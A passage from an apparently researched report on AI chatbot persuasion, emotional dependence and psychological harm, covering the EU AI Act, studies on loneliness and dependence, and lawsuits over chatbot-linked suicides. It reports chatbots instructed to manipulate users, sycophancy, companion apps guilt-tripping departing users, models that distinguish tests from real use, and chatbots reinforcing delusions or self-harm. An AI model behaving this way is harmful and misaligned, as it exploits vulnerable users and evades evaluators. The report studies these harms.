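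*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* reports that simple labels modelled on existing online shopping rules did not seem enough to make the chatbot's persuasion clear to participants, who found the full explanation after the experiment more informative. A shopper who sees the word "sponsored" learns that someone paid, but not that the assistant left out how often the product breaks down.

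False alarms are a serious problem for any such tool. Suppose one message in 100 is manipulative, and a detector catches 94% of those but also flags 5% of harmless messages. In 10,000 messages, it will correctly flag 94 and wrongly flag 495, so about five out of six warnings will be mistaken. Users may then ignore the warnings or, as Smith and colleagues caution, become too distrustful of AI in general. It is also unclear who would run the detector. A provider that profits from manipulation has little reason to flag it, while an independent developer doesn't know the provider's hidden instructions.

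### From a group effect to one person's decision

Suppose that 30 of every 100 shoppers who hear an assistant's slanted praise of a dishwasher buy it, while 20 of every 100 similar shoppers who don't hear it buy it anyway. If the praise puts nobody off, the 20 would have bought the dishwasher in either case, and the other 10 bought it because of the praise. With *p*₁ for the share of exposed people who make a choice and *p*₀ for the share of unexposed people who do, the share of exposed choosers who owe their choice to the exposure is

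(*p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁ = (0.30 − 0.20) / 0.30 = 1/3

The experiment shows that the praise changed some decisions, but not which ones. Without further evidence, each of the 30 buyers has a one-in-three chance of being among the 10 who bought because of it. If all 30 sued in a court that required each to prove that the praise more likely than not caused the purchase, all would lose, although 10 of the claims would be true. The probability exceeds one half only when exposure more than doubles the rate at which people make the choice.

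The same calculation works on the experiments described above, again assuming that exposure deterred nobody.

| Choice | Exposed group | Comparison group | *p*₁ | *p*₀ | Share due to exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsored product | Chatbot promotes it | Search placement | 61.2% | 22.4% | 63% |
| Sponsored product | Chatbot promotes it | Chatbot lists it first | 61.2% | 26.8% | 56% |
| Changing sides on an investment | Model told to manipulate | Cards | 65.1% | 35.2% | 46% |
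| Changing sides on an investment | Model told to manipulate | Model with a hidden goal | 65.1% | 62.3% | 4% (not distinguishable from zero) |
| Changing sides on a supplement | Model told to manipulate | Model with a hidden goal | 55.1% | 40.7% | 26% |

A participant who chose a sponsored product after the chatbot promoted it could therefore say that the promotion was probably the reason. For investments, the answer depends almost entirely on the comparison group. Nearly half of the participants who changed sides did so because they had talked to the model instead of reading cards, but hardly any did so because the model had been instructed to manipulate them. Article 5 requires that the technique cause the person to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, so the proper comparison is with the same chatbot without the technique. A comparison with no chatbot would count lawful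 persuasion as manipulation.

The assumption that exposure deters nobody is often false. Suppose the praise for the dishwasher also deterred five of the 20 people who would have bought it without the praise. Then 15 of the 30 buyers would owe their purchase to the praise, so the share would be one half instead of one third, with the same sales figures. The formula therefore gives a minimum, and an experiment that compares only totals cannot show how far the true share lies above it.

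Evidence about the individual can help more. If a shopper had told the assistant that she had decided on another model, she should be compared with people who had made the same decision. Perhaps only 5% of them would have switched without the praise, and 30% with it. The share of switches attributable to the praise would then be 83%, and she would have a good case. A conversation log may contain such a statement from before the influence began.

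An authority enforcing Article 5 has an easier task than an individual seeking compensation, because it can rely on the effect on a group without naming the people whose decisions changed. But it must also connect those decisions to significant harm, which experiments can rarely do. Akbulut and colleagues kept the stakes low in their experiments because it would be unethical to harm participants deliberately.

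### The evidence a regulator would need

To prove that a provider caused a bias, a regulator needs the system's instructions. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) examined a feature of the social network X in which the chatbot Grok adds context to users' posts. X had published the feature's implementation, so the researchers could run it themselves on posts about abortion. Grok supported posts against abortion more often than posts in favour of abortion rights, and the researchers traced the difference to a single guideline in X's instructions. Without the instructions, they could have detected the bias but not shown where it came from. Their audit does not establish that any reader changed their mind.

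To prove that a technique changed users' decisions, a regulator needs an experiment. Providers often already have results from testing new versions on some of their users. If a provider has none, the regulator could require it to remove the suspected technique for a random group of users and compare their decisions with everybody else's. Removing the technique is easier to defend than exposing new people to something harmful. Random assignment is important because people who follow a chatbot's advice may differ from those who don't in ways that also affect what they choose.

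The experiment also has to be large enough. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 30% at the usual significance level, researchers need about 290 people in each group. To detect a rise from 20% to 21%, they need about 25,600 in each group. A big provider already has that many users, but a regulator would have to recruit and pay participants. The regulator would also need separate results for vulnerable users, because an average can hide the effect on them.

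Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so tests before release cannot replace evidence from real use. Logs from real use avoid this problem. To be useful, they should record the system's version and instructions, what the user had said beforehand, what the chatbot replied and, where possible, what the user did next. But users often make the decision elsewhere, in a shop or a message to a former partner, and the provider may have no record of it.

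Giving a regulator access to chat logs would seriously intrude on users' privacy, because people tell chatbots about illnesses, affairs and suicidal thoughts. The regulator could reduce the intrusion by using a method like Clio to see only counts and summaries. Sharma and colleagues published their rating instructions, so a regulator could have other providers run the same analysis and compare the results. But the researchers also found that the summaries did not always match the conversations, and someone has to read at least some transcripts to find such errors. A regulator could limit full access to users who complain and agree to share their logs, but people who still believe what the chatbot told them are unlikely to complain.

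Records also have to be kept long enough to show gradual manipulation. Sharma and colleagues could examine only one conversation at a time, and they had to use rated conversations to study trends because Anthropic keeps ordinary ones for a limited period. If an AI companion wears down a user's resistance over six months, there will be evidence of it only if the provider keeps six months of conversations and can link them to the same person. But keeping them also gives the provider more material to manipulate the user with, and exposes more of her life if the records leak.

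## Digital dependence: what it is and what the evidence shows

Digital dependence is continued use of a digital system when the person finds that use hard to control and it displaces other parts of their life. Emotional dependence on an AI system is one form. People can become dependent on a chatbot that never manipulates them, simply because it is pleasant, useful and always available. Loss of control and displacement can also occur separately. A nurse who can't resist a two-minute chat with a chatbot before bed has lost some control but given up very little. A retired man who neglects his garden to write stories with a chatbot for six hours a day has given something up, but he may be able to stop whenever he likes.

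### Heavy use, habit, reliance, attachment and addiction

People often use "dependence" to mean different things, including heavy use and habit. Heavy use refers only to the amount of time spent or the number of messages sent. A student may spend four hours a day with a chatbot before an exam and none the day after. A habit is something a person does with little thought in response to a familiar cue, such as opening an app on the bus. Many people break a habit without much trouble once they have a reason to.

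A person relies on a tool if they would do a task much worse without it, as many drivers rely on satellite navigation. Such reliance can be harmful. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (Dagnino, Fante and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 studies and found converging evidence that people who hand over too much of their thinking to AI lose skills and perform worse when it is unavailable. But people can rely on a tool without wanting to spend time with it.

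Emotional attachment means a person cares about the system and would miss it. Someone can be as fond of an AI companion as of a pet and still sleep well and see friends. Addiction, in the clinical sense, is a disorder in which loss of control causes serious distress or damage to a person's life.

Digital dependence is a wider category than addiction because it does not require a clinical level of damage. It still involves more than heavy use, habit, attachment or reliance on a tool, so a survey that measures any of these does not show how many people are dependent.

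### The clinical criteria

The World Health Organization's diagnostic manual, ICD-11, recognises two behavioural addictions, gambling disorder and gaming disorder. A clinician diagnosing either looks for three signs:

1. The person has lost control over when, how often or how long they gamble or play.
2. The activity takes priority over other interests and daily activities.
3. The person continues, or does even more, despite harm to their health, work or relationships.

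The pattern must also cause marked distress or significant impairment, and clinicians normally expect it to have lasted at least 12 months. The American Psychiatric Association's manual, DSM-5-TR, recognises gambling disorder but lists internet gaming disorder only as a condition for further study. A person must meet five of the nine proposed criteria within a year.

Neither manual contains a diagnosis of dependence on AI. ICD-11 has a residual category for other addictive behaviours, which a clinician could perhaps use for a severe case, but it gives no criteria specific to chatbots. The lack of a diagnosis doesn't prove that nobody has the problem, since clinics were treating people for compulsive gaming long before ICD-11 took effect in 2022 and recognised gaming disorder. But if a law protected only people with a recognised diagnosis of AI dependence, nobody would currently qualify.

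Researchers also disagree about whether digital dependence should be understood as addiction. The proposed criteria for gaming addiction include withdrawal, meaning distress when the person can't play. Distress at losing an AI companion is harder to interpret, because people also grieve when a friend moves away. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) describes a user who complained that an AI companion no longer sent gifts, flowers and poems. That complaint might count as withdrawal on an addiction questionnaire, but it sounds at least as much like disappointment with a partner.

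### Questionnaires and their weaknesses

Researchers usually measure dependence by asking people how far they agree with a list of statements. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* (2026) identifies at least seven such questionnaires, each supported by only a few studies. One of them, the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale, has 11 items on matters such as preoccupation, loss of control and impaired functioning. Its developers tested it on 1,040 adults in Taiwan. *Development and validation of the conversational AI dependence scale* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents another, with 20 items on lack of control, withdrawal, use of the chatbot to change one's mood, and negative effects. This scale is fairly close to the clinical criteria, but it was designed for Chinese college students.

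Many questionnaires combine different things in one score. Dagnino and colleagues describe one that includes "I find it difficult to stop using ChatGPT", "ChatGPT is like an intimate friend" and a statement about preferring ChatGPT for finding information. Someone who can't stop using ChatGPT and someone who just thinks it is a good search tool could therefore get similar scores. Questionnaires may also not measure what the study set out to examine. Of the six studies in the review that set out to examine emotional dependence, only one mainly measured it. Four measured addictive behaviour, and one used a mixture.

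Researchers have often adapted their questions about AI dependence from scales for smartphones, social media or computers, and in one case from a scale for fast-food addiction. This saves work, but it assumes that AI dependence resembles those problems, which the research ought to test.

Most of these studies surveyed people only once. More than half recruited students, so their results may not apply to older people living alone. The eight-item AI Chatbot Dependence Scale has no clinical cut-off, according to *Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Dependence, Anxiety, and Depressive Symptoms in University Students*. Researchers can therefore use it to compare groups, but not to estimate what percentage of students are dependent. *AI Chatbot Dependence as an Indirect Link*, which uses the same scale, interprets the scores as degrees of reliance, not as evidence of addiction.

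### Evidence from ChatGPT users

OpenAI used conversations instead of questionnaires to estimate that 0.15% of users active in a given week, and 0.03% of messages, showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT (*Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, OpenAI, 2025). ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time (*OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts*, Dataconomy, 2025), so the estimate represents about 1.2 million people.

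OpenAI looked for signs of exclusive attachment at the expense of a person's relationships, well-being or obligations. Such signs resemble displacement but don't establish that the person has lost control. The estimate could be much too high or much too low. If OpenAI's detection method wrongly flagged one user in 1,000, two thirds of the estimated 0.15% would be false alarms. But someone who has given up friends for ChatGPT may never mention it in a conversation. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change such low figures considerably and that later estimates may not be comparable.

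In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), Phang, Lampe and colleagues from OpenAI and MIT ran automated checks for emotional content on more than 3 million conversations. They compared randomly chosen users of the chatbot's voice mode with "power users", who had been among the top 1,000 by number of voice messages on at least one day. Emotional content was concentrated in a small group, while most of the people studied used the chatbot in fairly neutral or practical ways.

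The researchers also received 4,076 survey responses. Power users were slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend and to be upset by changes in its voice or personality, but only a minority of either group saw it as a friend. The small difference suggests that heavy use is not the same as emotional attachment. But the respondents chose to answer a pop-up on the ChatGPT website, so they may not have been typical.

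In the accompanying trial, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT in different ways for four weeks. Some typed, some talked to a neutral voice and some talked to a more engaging one. The researchers also varied whether the conversations were personal, impersonal or open-ended. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use.

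Neither the kind of chatbot nor the kind of conversation had a significant effect on these outcomes, but people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, including greater loneliness and dependence. Although the trial was randomised, the researchers did not assign anyone to heavy or light use, so this second finding is only a correlation. The trial also can't show how participants would have fared without ChatGPT, because all of them used it.

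Phang and colleagues report that participants with voice versions did better than those who typed, after the analysis adjusted for time spent. This comparison is less reliable than it looks because the version people received may have affected how long they used it, and comparing people with similar usage can then undo the benefit of random assignment.

### Whether chatbots relieve loneliness

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) measured people's loneliness before and after a conversation, and found that talking to an AI companion reduced it about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. In a further study, people who used a companion over a week also became less lonely. The benefit seemed to come mainly from feeling heard. Participants had underestimated how much the companion would help them. Low expectations or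 fear of looking foolish may put off some people who would benefit.

A two-week trial at the University of British Columbia had a less encouraging result. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that 296 first-semester students either texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a supportive AI friend or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. The chatbot did no more to reduce loneliness than the journal. Only the students who texted another student became less lonely, by about 9% according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*.

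These results are compatible if a conversation brings only brief relief. They may also differ because new students are surrounded by potential friends and can end up meeting a stranger they text, an alternative that housebound people don't have.

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano had 183 people either talk to a companion chatbot or play word games for at least ten minutes a day. After 21 days, the two groups showed no significant difference on average in social health or relationships. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that in a follow-up four weeks later, the word games proved more habit-forming than the chatbot. Evidence that a chatbot forms habits is a poor argument for banning it, since few people would conclude that word games need a ban.

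Clinicians normally expect a behavioural addiction to develop over a year, and all these trials were much shorter. The trials can detect early changes in loneliness or attachment, but they can't rule out serious dependence in a few people who use a companion for years.

### Which comes first, the loneliness or the chatbot

Studies of existing users last longer but have trouble separating cause from effect. Lonely people may turn to chatbots, chatbots may make people lonelier, or something else, such as a bereavement, may cause both the loneliness and the use. Simply comparing users with non-users can therefore mislead. In an invented example, 200 of 1,000 people are lonely, and a companion app attracts 120 of them and 160 of the other 800. The app then relieves the loneliness of 30 users and makes nobody lonelier, yet 32% of users are still lonely, compared with 11% of non-users.

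| | Users | Non-users |
|---|---|---|
| Lonely before the app | 120 of 280 (43%) | 80 of 720 (11%) |
| Lonely afterwards | 90 of 280 (32%) | 80 of 720 (11%) |

A survey taken afterwards would find that users are nearly three times as likely as non-users to be lonely, although the app has only helped. Surveying the same people repeatedly would show the improvement in this example, but it wouldn't rule out every other cause, since people's circumstances also change between surveys.

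In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), Folk and Dunn followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. When they measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation, increased use of chatbots for company predicted more loneliness later. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but using chatbots did not significantly reduce their sense of connection. Loneliness and chatbot use may well reinforce each other, but the study is weak evidence of harm because the result depended on the measure used. Folk and Dunn also urge caution because their analysis was exploratory.

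Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again after about a year. Those who had used the chatbots more intensively at the start tended to remain more involved with them. People who remained more involved tended to have lower well-being, and the analysis suggests that spending less time with other people in person largely explained the link. The effects were small, and because the researchers measured involvement, time with others and well-being in the same follow-up survey, they can't tell whether chatbot use reduced time with friends or whether people who already spent less time with friends turned to chatbots. By the follow-up, 108 of the 439 had stopped using Character.AI, which suggests that many people who try companions can stop using them.

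### A pensioner, a programmer and a teenager

An isolated pensioner might talk to an AI companion every day and feel better for it. On these facts she is not dependent, because nothing suggests that she has trouble stopping or has given anything up. She may be attached to the companion and would be sad if the provider closed it, but that does not show dependence, since she would probably also be sad if her favourite radio programme ended.

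Some evidence suggests that companions help people like her. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* (Chen, Yang and Chang, 2026) surveyed 427 people aged 60 or over in Guangzhou, China. The 168 who used AI for company were less lonely than similar people who didn't, and the difference was largest among those with the fewest friends and relatives to turn to. But users who were more emotionally dependent were lonelier. The survey took place only once, so it can't show whether the companions caused either difference. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports almost the opposite, with lower well-being among people with small social networks who seek emotional support from companions.

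Randomised trials haven't settled whether conversational and socially assistive AI reduces loneliness in older people. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* combines three trials with 190 participants and finds no significant reduction, but the result is uncertain enough to be consistent with a large benefit or a large harm. Better-known evidence from robots that talk to older people can also mislead. *Participant Characteristics Associated With Loneliness Reduction During a Digital Social Robot Intervention* (Murayama and Takase, 2026) analyses a trial in which loneliness fell most among people in Japan who had little social contact, but human operators were speaking through the robot.

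The pensioner's report that she feels better is therefore important but not decisive. Her use would look more like dependence if she began ignoring her daughter's calls to stay with the companion and couldn't keep to her own decision to spend less time on it. Talking to it every day is not, by itself, evidence of dependence.

A programmer who can no longer work without an AI assistant relies on it heavily, which may hurt her career if the service fails or she has to take a test without it. She has digital dependence only if she also struggles to control her use and it crowds out other parts of her life. If she closes the assistant at six and goes to choir practice, her problem is a lack of skills rather than compulsive use.

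Questionnaires could easily misclassify a programmer who relies on AI for her work as dependent. *A One-Year Longitudinal Study Examining the Direct and Indirect Effects* measures dependence with items such as "I feel anxious and upset when I cannot use artificial intelligence", and a programmer with a deadline could honestly agree. The scale that *AI anxiety and AI dependence among undergraduates* uses is more helpful here, because it scores delegating tasks separately from emotional dependence and loss of control. Even an item about failed attempts to cut down needs a follow-up question, since she may have failed because of the demands of her job, for example if her employer now expects twice as much code.

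The teenager has stopped seeing friends and spends his evenings with an AI companion. This is the most worrying of the three cases, but it is unclear which came first. If his friends dropped him in September and he downloaded the app in October, he may have turned to the companion because he was isolated. The companion could still be making his isolation worse, for example by removing any reason to look for new friends.

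A parent or counsellor could learn more by asking the teenager whether he wants to go out, whether he has tried to cut down and what happens when someone invites him. If he wants to go but repeatedly stays in because he can't leave the AI companion, he is emotionally dependent. If he has nobody to see, taking away the app may only leave him lonelier. A clinician diagnosing gaming disorder would normally wait a year to be sure, but that makes little sense here because a year without friends is a large part of a teenager's life.

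### Features of the design that encourage dependence

Dagnino and colleagues report that surveys link emotional dependence to loneliness and an anxious attachment style. Providers can't control these characteristics of their users, so regulators need to know which product features make dependence more likely. Randomised experiments can identify those features.

The most detailed evidence comes from Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. The researchers altered the internal calculations of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, as it wrote, to increase or decrease its tendency to seek a relationship with the user. This tendency included joking, simulating emotion, claiming lived experiences and showing a personal interest in the user. In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults each talked to one of five versions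 of the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

The relationship-seeking versions left people 6 points sadder on a 100-point scale when conversations ended than the colder versions did, and about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. People at first found them 11 points more engaging, but this lead had fallen to 4 points by the twentieth session. Users did not find them more helpful, and they brought no measurable improvement in mental or social health. People wanted to continue with something they were enjoying less, a pattern researchers also see in addiction.

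Kirk and colleagues found that pattern in 23% of all participants, including those who had talked to the colder versions. Relationship-seeking added about one case for every 23 people exposed to it. Combined with conversations about emotional subjects instead of politics, it added about one for every 11. These people weren't necessarily dependent, because the researchers measured sadness at parting, not loss of control or neglected friendships. But the pattern is an early sign that a provider could look for in its own tests.

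The moderately relationship-seeking version produced the most attachment, while the most intense one put people off. The typical model released in 2025 was already fairly close to that moderate level. A rule covering only extravagant declarations of love would therefore miss the style most likely to make people attached.

Memory had surprisingly little effect. Participants clearly noticed when the chatbot remembered them and saw it as slightly more of a friend, but memory did not significantly increase their sadness at parting or their wish for future companionship. Four weeks of short conversations may be too little for shared history to matter. For now, the evidence supports limits on simulated affection more strongly than limits on memory.

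*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that assigned 1,364 people to discuss personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to use no chatbot, for three weeks. Those with the sycophantic chatbot became less satisfied with their real social lives than those with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They also became almost as inclined to ask the chatbot for personal advice as to ask close friends and family. They did not spend less time with other people, at least within the three weeks.

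In another of the researchers' experiments, 500 people tried all three styles without being told which was which. Of these, 55% chose to continue with the sycophantic one, mainly because it was easy to talk to and seemed to understand them. Giving users a choice of personality is therefore unlikely to remove the risk.

AI companions that claim to have needs may be harder to leave. Interviewees in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) felt responsible for their companions' feelings, and one said that hers constantly asked her to reassure it of her love. Interviews can't show how often this leads to dependence, but it could plausibly weaken a person's control over stopping. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes an audit in which five of six companion apps used guilt or similar tactics when users said goodbye, and these tactics significantly increased engagement.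 This is direct evidence that such tactics can keep users in a conversation, but not yet that they cause long-term dependence.

Fang and colleagues found no significant effect of voice, so the case against it is weak. None of these trials separately tested notifications, rewards for daily use or round-the-clock availability, so their contribution to dependence on chatbots is uncertain.

Providers can change some of this behaviour quickly. OpenAI estimates that an update in October 2025 reduced unsuitable replies, as judged by its own standards, by about 80% in conversations about emotional reliance. It did this partly by training the model to encourage contact with other people. The company measured ChatGPT's replies, not whether users became less dependent.

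## Psychological harm: what counts and how it is proved

Psychological harm is damage to a person's mental health or emotional well-being, and its effects range from brief distress to death. A chatbot can cause it without making the user dependent, for instance by encouraging a suicidal thought in a single conversation. Laws differ on how serious the harm must be, and courts have only begun to decide when a company's design caused it.

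### Degrees of harm

| Degree | Example | A law that can apply at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Passing distress | A user cries because a companion's personality changed overnight | EU data protection law, if unlawful use of personal data caused the distress |
| Serious and lasting distress without a diagnosis | A user sleeps badly and avoids people for months | Canadian negligence law |
| Diagnosable illness | A user develops major depression or a psychotic episode | English negligence law; the EU's revised Product Liability Directive |
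| Self-harm or death | A user attempts suicide | Personal injury and wrongful-death law |

In a 2023 case against the Austrian postal service, the EU's Court of Justice held that people can claim compensation under data protection law however mild their distress. They must still prove that they suffered it and that the unlawful processing caused it. Canada's Supreme Court held in *Saadati v. Moorhead* (2017) that a claimant needs no diagnosis, but the disturbance must be serious, prolonged and worse than ordinary annoyance. English courts generally require a recognised psychiatric illness in negligence cases. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive similarly requires "medically recognised" damage to psychological health. It treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

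The AI Act's ban requires significant harm but not a diagnosis. Many US states restrict negligence claims for purely emotional harm, which may help explain why so many lawsuits against chatbot companies concern suicide, self-harm or psychosis.

A small loss of well-being, such as the slight fall in social satisfaction that Ibrahim and colleagues found with a sycophantic chatbot, is below most of these thresholds. Nobody could sue over that, but across 100 million users it might add up to more unhappiness than a few hundred serious illnesses would cause. Compensation law has no good way to handle such a loss, so any remedy would have to come from a regulator.

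### Harm that builds up over months

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act applies only if a system causes people to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. This test works for a single bad investment but is hard to apply to harm that builds up slowly. Suppose a student starts by asking a chatbot about homework, then tells it about her worries, and after seven months confides in nobody else. She never decided to give up her friends. An authority could examine each evening's decision to keep talking, but each one was harmless. It could instead examine a decision at the end, such as an attempt to hurt herself, but would then have to explain how hundreds of earlier replies led to it.

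Tests of single replies can miss failures that emerge in long conversations. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and can deteriorate in long ones. A reviewer who tries one alarming message in a new conversation may therefore see a much better reply than a user gets after hours of talk.

Negligence law works better here because courts can judge a company's conduct over years. In California asbestos cases, claimants can win by showing that a company's product contributed substantially to their total exposure, and so to their risk of cancer, without identifying the fibre that caused the disease. A court could treat months of chatbot replies in the same way. But doctors know that asbestos causes cancer, and there is far less evidence that conversations with chatbots cause mental illness.

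### Lawsuits against chatbot companies

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, filed in a federal court in Florida in October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google for defective design, failure to warn, negligence and deceptive business practices, among other claims. Her son Sewell Setzer had died by suicide that February, aged 14, after months of conversations with characters on Character.AI. Garcia alleged that the app drew him into an emotional and sexualised relationship and that the company released it to children without adequate safeguards or warnings.

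The companies argued that the US First Amendment, which protects free speech, barred the case. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of it proceed. She accepted that Character Technologies could rely on its users' right to receive speech, but was not prepared at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. She also allowed the product claims where they concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas expressed in it. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury considered whether the app caused the death and no appeal court reviewed the ruling on speech.

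In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in San Francisco in August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine allege that ChatGPT contributed to his suicide at 16. He had started using it for schoolwork about seven months before his death. According to the complaint, the chatbot discouraged him from confiding in his mother, gave him information about suicide and offered to draft a note. The parents also allege that OpenAI's monitoring flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but the conversations continued. Their claims include defective design, failure to warn and negligence.

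OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. It says that he had suicidal thoughts long before he used the chatbot, that he broke the terms of use, and that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The case does not appear to have reached a verdict.

Many more suits have followed. In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) counted 13 new complaints on 13 and 14 October alone, including eight from state attorneys general. Courts have coordinated many of the private cases in California. One of the new suits concerns the death of a 15-year-old, according to Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents claimants. General-purpose assistants feature as prominently in this litigation as companion apps. In a case reported in Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot*, parents say that Gemini, on a school-issued laptop, led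 their healthy 13-year-old daughter into an obsession that put her life at risk.

Unlike the families, the states mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming that its products were safe when they were not. Bernard and Hendrix report that the states also cite the models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company works to manipulate users and make them dependent. These are still allegations. A state can try to prove a false safety claim by comparing it with what the company knew, without establishing why a particular child became ill.

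### What the social media trials decided

Courts have got further with social media. A woman known as K.G.M. sued the owners of several platforms, saying she had used the platforms compulsively since she was six. She blamed features including infinite scroll, autoplay and constant notifications, according to Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Verdicts Against Meta and YouTube Signal New Era*. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial, leaving Meta, which owns Instagram, and Google, which owns YouTube, as defendants.

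The companies relied on the First Amendment and on Section 230, a US law that protects online services from liability for what other people post. They said that any harm came from the posts and videos K.G.M. saw. Judge Carolyn Kuhl rejected this argument in the Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Minute Order* (2025). She reasoned that a feature that draws a user into compulsive viewing can be a cause of harm even if other people made the content. K.G.M. had testified that infinite scroll and autoplay harmed her, and an expert witness was prepared to say that such features could cause injuries like hers. Kuhl left the jury to decide whether the features had harmed K.G.M.

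In March 2026, the jury found for K.G.M. after more than 40 hours of deliberation (Fortune, 2026). According to the Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026), jurors found that Meta was negligent in designing or operating Instagram, that it failed to warn of a danger users would not realise, and that each failure was a substantial factor in harming her. They also found YouTube negligent. K.G.M.'s lawyers said the vote was ten to two, according to the legal news service MLex, which reports $3 million in compensation and another $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta to pay 70%.

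Kuhl upheld the verdict in June. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* quotes her finding of substantial evidence that Meta's design caused the harm "regardless of the content that was ultimately viewed or shared". Meta appealed in July, according to the Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). In Scientific American's *What the Meta and Google verdict means for your social media feed*, the legal scholar Eric Goldman expects the companies to argue, among other things, that the jury could not cleanly separate the platforms' effects from those of earlier trauma.

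The verdict concerns one person and does not bind other courts. The verdict form covered Instagram's "design or operation" as a whole, so nobody can tell whether the jurors blamed infinite scroll, notifications or the combination. The next Los Angeles test case might have added evidence, but all the defendants settled, Snap last, according to CBS News' *Snap reaches settlement in social media addiction lawsuit ahead of trial*.

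New Mexico instead sued Meta over the company's own conduct, under a law against unfair business practices. The New Mexico Department of Justice reports that a jury found 75,000 violations at $5,000 each, totaling $375 million. After a second trial, held without a jury, on whether Meta had created a public nuisance, a judge ordered the company to pay $567 million to repair harm to young people (KANW's *New Mexico judge orders Meta to pay $567M* (2026)).

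In August Meta also agreed to a proposed settlement with 51 attorneys general. It would pay $12.19 billion over ten years, or $17.1 billion if other platforms accept similar terms, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Agrees to Pay Up to $18 Billion Over Social Media Claims* (2026). Settlements change products without establishing whether those products caused harm. In another case, Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits* reports that a California appeals court refused to revive negligence and nuisance claims by four school districts.

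These decisions help claimants against chatbot companies less than they might seem to. Kuhl could separate infinite scroll from the videos it delivered, but a chatbot's words are the product, and a companion that encourages despair does so through those words. A chatbot company therefore has a stronger argument than a social media company that a claim concerns speech, although its argument under Section 230, which protects companies from liability for other people's content, is weaker because its own system wrote the reply.

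### Delusions linked to chatbot use

A delusion is a false belief that a person holds firmly despite clear evidence against it. Journalists often call delusions that develop during chatbot use "AI psychosis", but this is not a diagnosis. A chatbot might trigger a delusion in someone who would otherwise have stayed well, or worsen an existing one by agreeing with it when a friend would have objected. It might also become the subject of a delusion that would have developed anyway, as radio and television did for earlier patients.

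Most of the clinical evidence comes from individual cases. In 2025, the psychiatrist Joseph Pierre and colleagues described a 26-year-old woman who had never been psychotic and came to believe that she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot. In her chat logs, the chatbot encouraged the idea and assured her that she wasn't crazy. She recovered in hospital on antipsychotic medication. Three months later she stopped the medication, continued to use chatbots intensively and became psychotic again. The logs are unusually good evidence of what the chatbot contributed, but she had also slept very little before the first episode and was taking prescription stimulants, either of which can help bring on psychosis.

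Søren Østergaard and colleagues in Denmark searched the health records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients and found 38 whose chatbot use appeared to have had harmful consequences, with worsening delusions among the most common. The true number could be higher, because clinicians don't always ask about chatbots or record the answer. But all these patients were already receiving psychiatric care, and a note that someone's delusions grew while they were using a chatbot does not prove that the chatbot was the cause.

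Data on the general population are weaker still. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, but it gives no comparison group. A large 2019 review found about 27 new cases of psychotic disorder per 100,000 people a year. At that rate, 800 million users would include about 216,000 new cases a year even if ChatGPT had no effect, so there could be thousands of alarming stories without any increase in psychosis. To detect an increase, researchers would need to compare rates among similar people who use chatbots to different degrees, and record who was already unwell when they started. The case reports make it plausible that chatbots worsen some delusions, but nobody yet knows how often they cause psychosis in people who would otherwise have stayed well.

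### The argument about causes

A full case that a company's design injured a user has four premises:

1. The user was harmed.
2. The system's conduct contributed to the harm.
3. A safer design was available.
4. That design would have prevented the harm or made it less severe.

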